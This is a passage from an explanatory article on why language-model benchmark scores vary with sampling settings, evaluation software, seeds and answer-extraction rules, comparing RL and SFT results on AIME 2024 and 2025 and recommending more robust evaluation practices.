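- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved them by up to eight.
- Running the same test on different computer clusters moved one model's AIME score by up to eight.
- Switching between two evaluation programs moved one model from 22.2% to 17.7% on AIME and left another at 26.6%.

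Low token limits and missing chat templates also reduced scores. These effects are smaller on larger tests with a fixed setup. Lambert reports that the standard deviation was between 0.25 and 1.5 points for most of Olmo 3's evaluations.

Under one standard setup, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most RL versions of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model were not significantly better than the original. They concluded that RL is prone to overfitting, while SFT generalises well, which is almost the reverse of Chu and colleagues' claim. Their evidence includes a comparison of two years' AIME problems:

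| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| LIMR, RL from that base | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero, RL from that base | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| OpenThinker, SFT from that model | 30.5% | 26.0% |

The two RL models improved on the 2024 problems but not on the 2025 ones, which is a good reason to distrust their 2024 gains. The table is weaker evidence about SFT and RL in general, because OpenThinker learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, while the RL models had no such teacher. The RL models also had different starting points and a limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with OpenThinker's 32,768.

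Repeating an evaluation does not show how much the score would change if researchers retrained the model. In Li's first runs, most methods gave identical scores with different seeds because the software never passed the seed to the part that shuffles the data. The runs were copies of one another, which made training seem to vary hardly at all. After Li fixed the bug, two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

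Li also trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, found none significantly better than the original, and concluded that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point. The experiment was too small to establish that, since even ORPO's average, which was 4.1 points higher than DPO's, was not significantly better after correction for 19 comparisons.

### Separating skill from format

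Marking the same responses with two extraction rules takes almost no extra work. If the models rank in the same order under both rules, the choice of rule is unlikely to have decided the result. If the order changes, the evaluator can read the responses that were marked differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues also recommend using a matching program that counts equivalent expressions, such as ½ and 0.5, as the same answer.

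Reporting format failures separately shows how uncertain an accuracy score is. Suppose a program marks 50% of a model's responses right and 20% wrong, and finds no answer in the other 30%. The share of correct solutions could be from 50% to 80%. If a second model has 60% marked right and 2% with no answer found, its share is between 60% and 62%, so its higher score does not show that it is better at mathematics than the first. Dropping the responses with no answer found would raise the first model's score to 71%, but this overstates its accuracy if it fails to finish mainly on hard problems.

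Each model also needs suitable settings, because a shared temperature or template can favour whichever model it fits. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. The starting model should get as many tuning trials as the trained ones, again on problems outside the test. For small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten evaluation seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation.

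Lin and colleagues' fake environment is a useful extra check when an SFT model fails under new instructions. If the model's score recovers when the environment accepts the old answer format, the model can still do the task but is not following the prompt.
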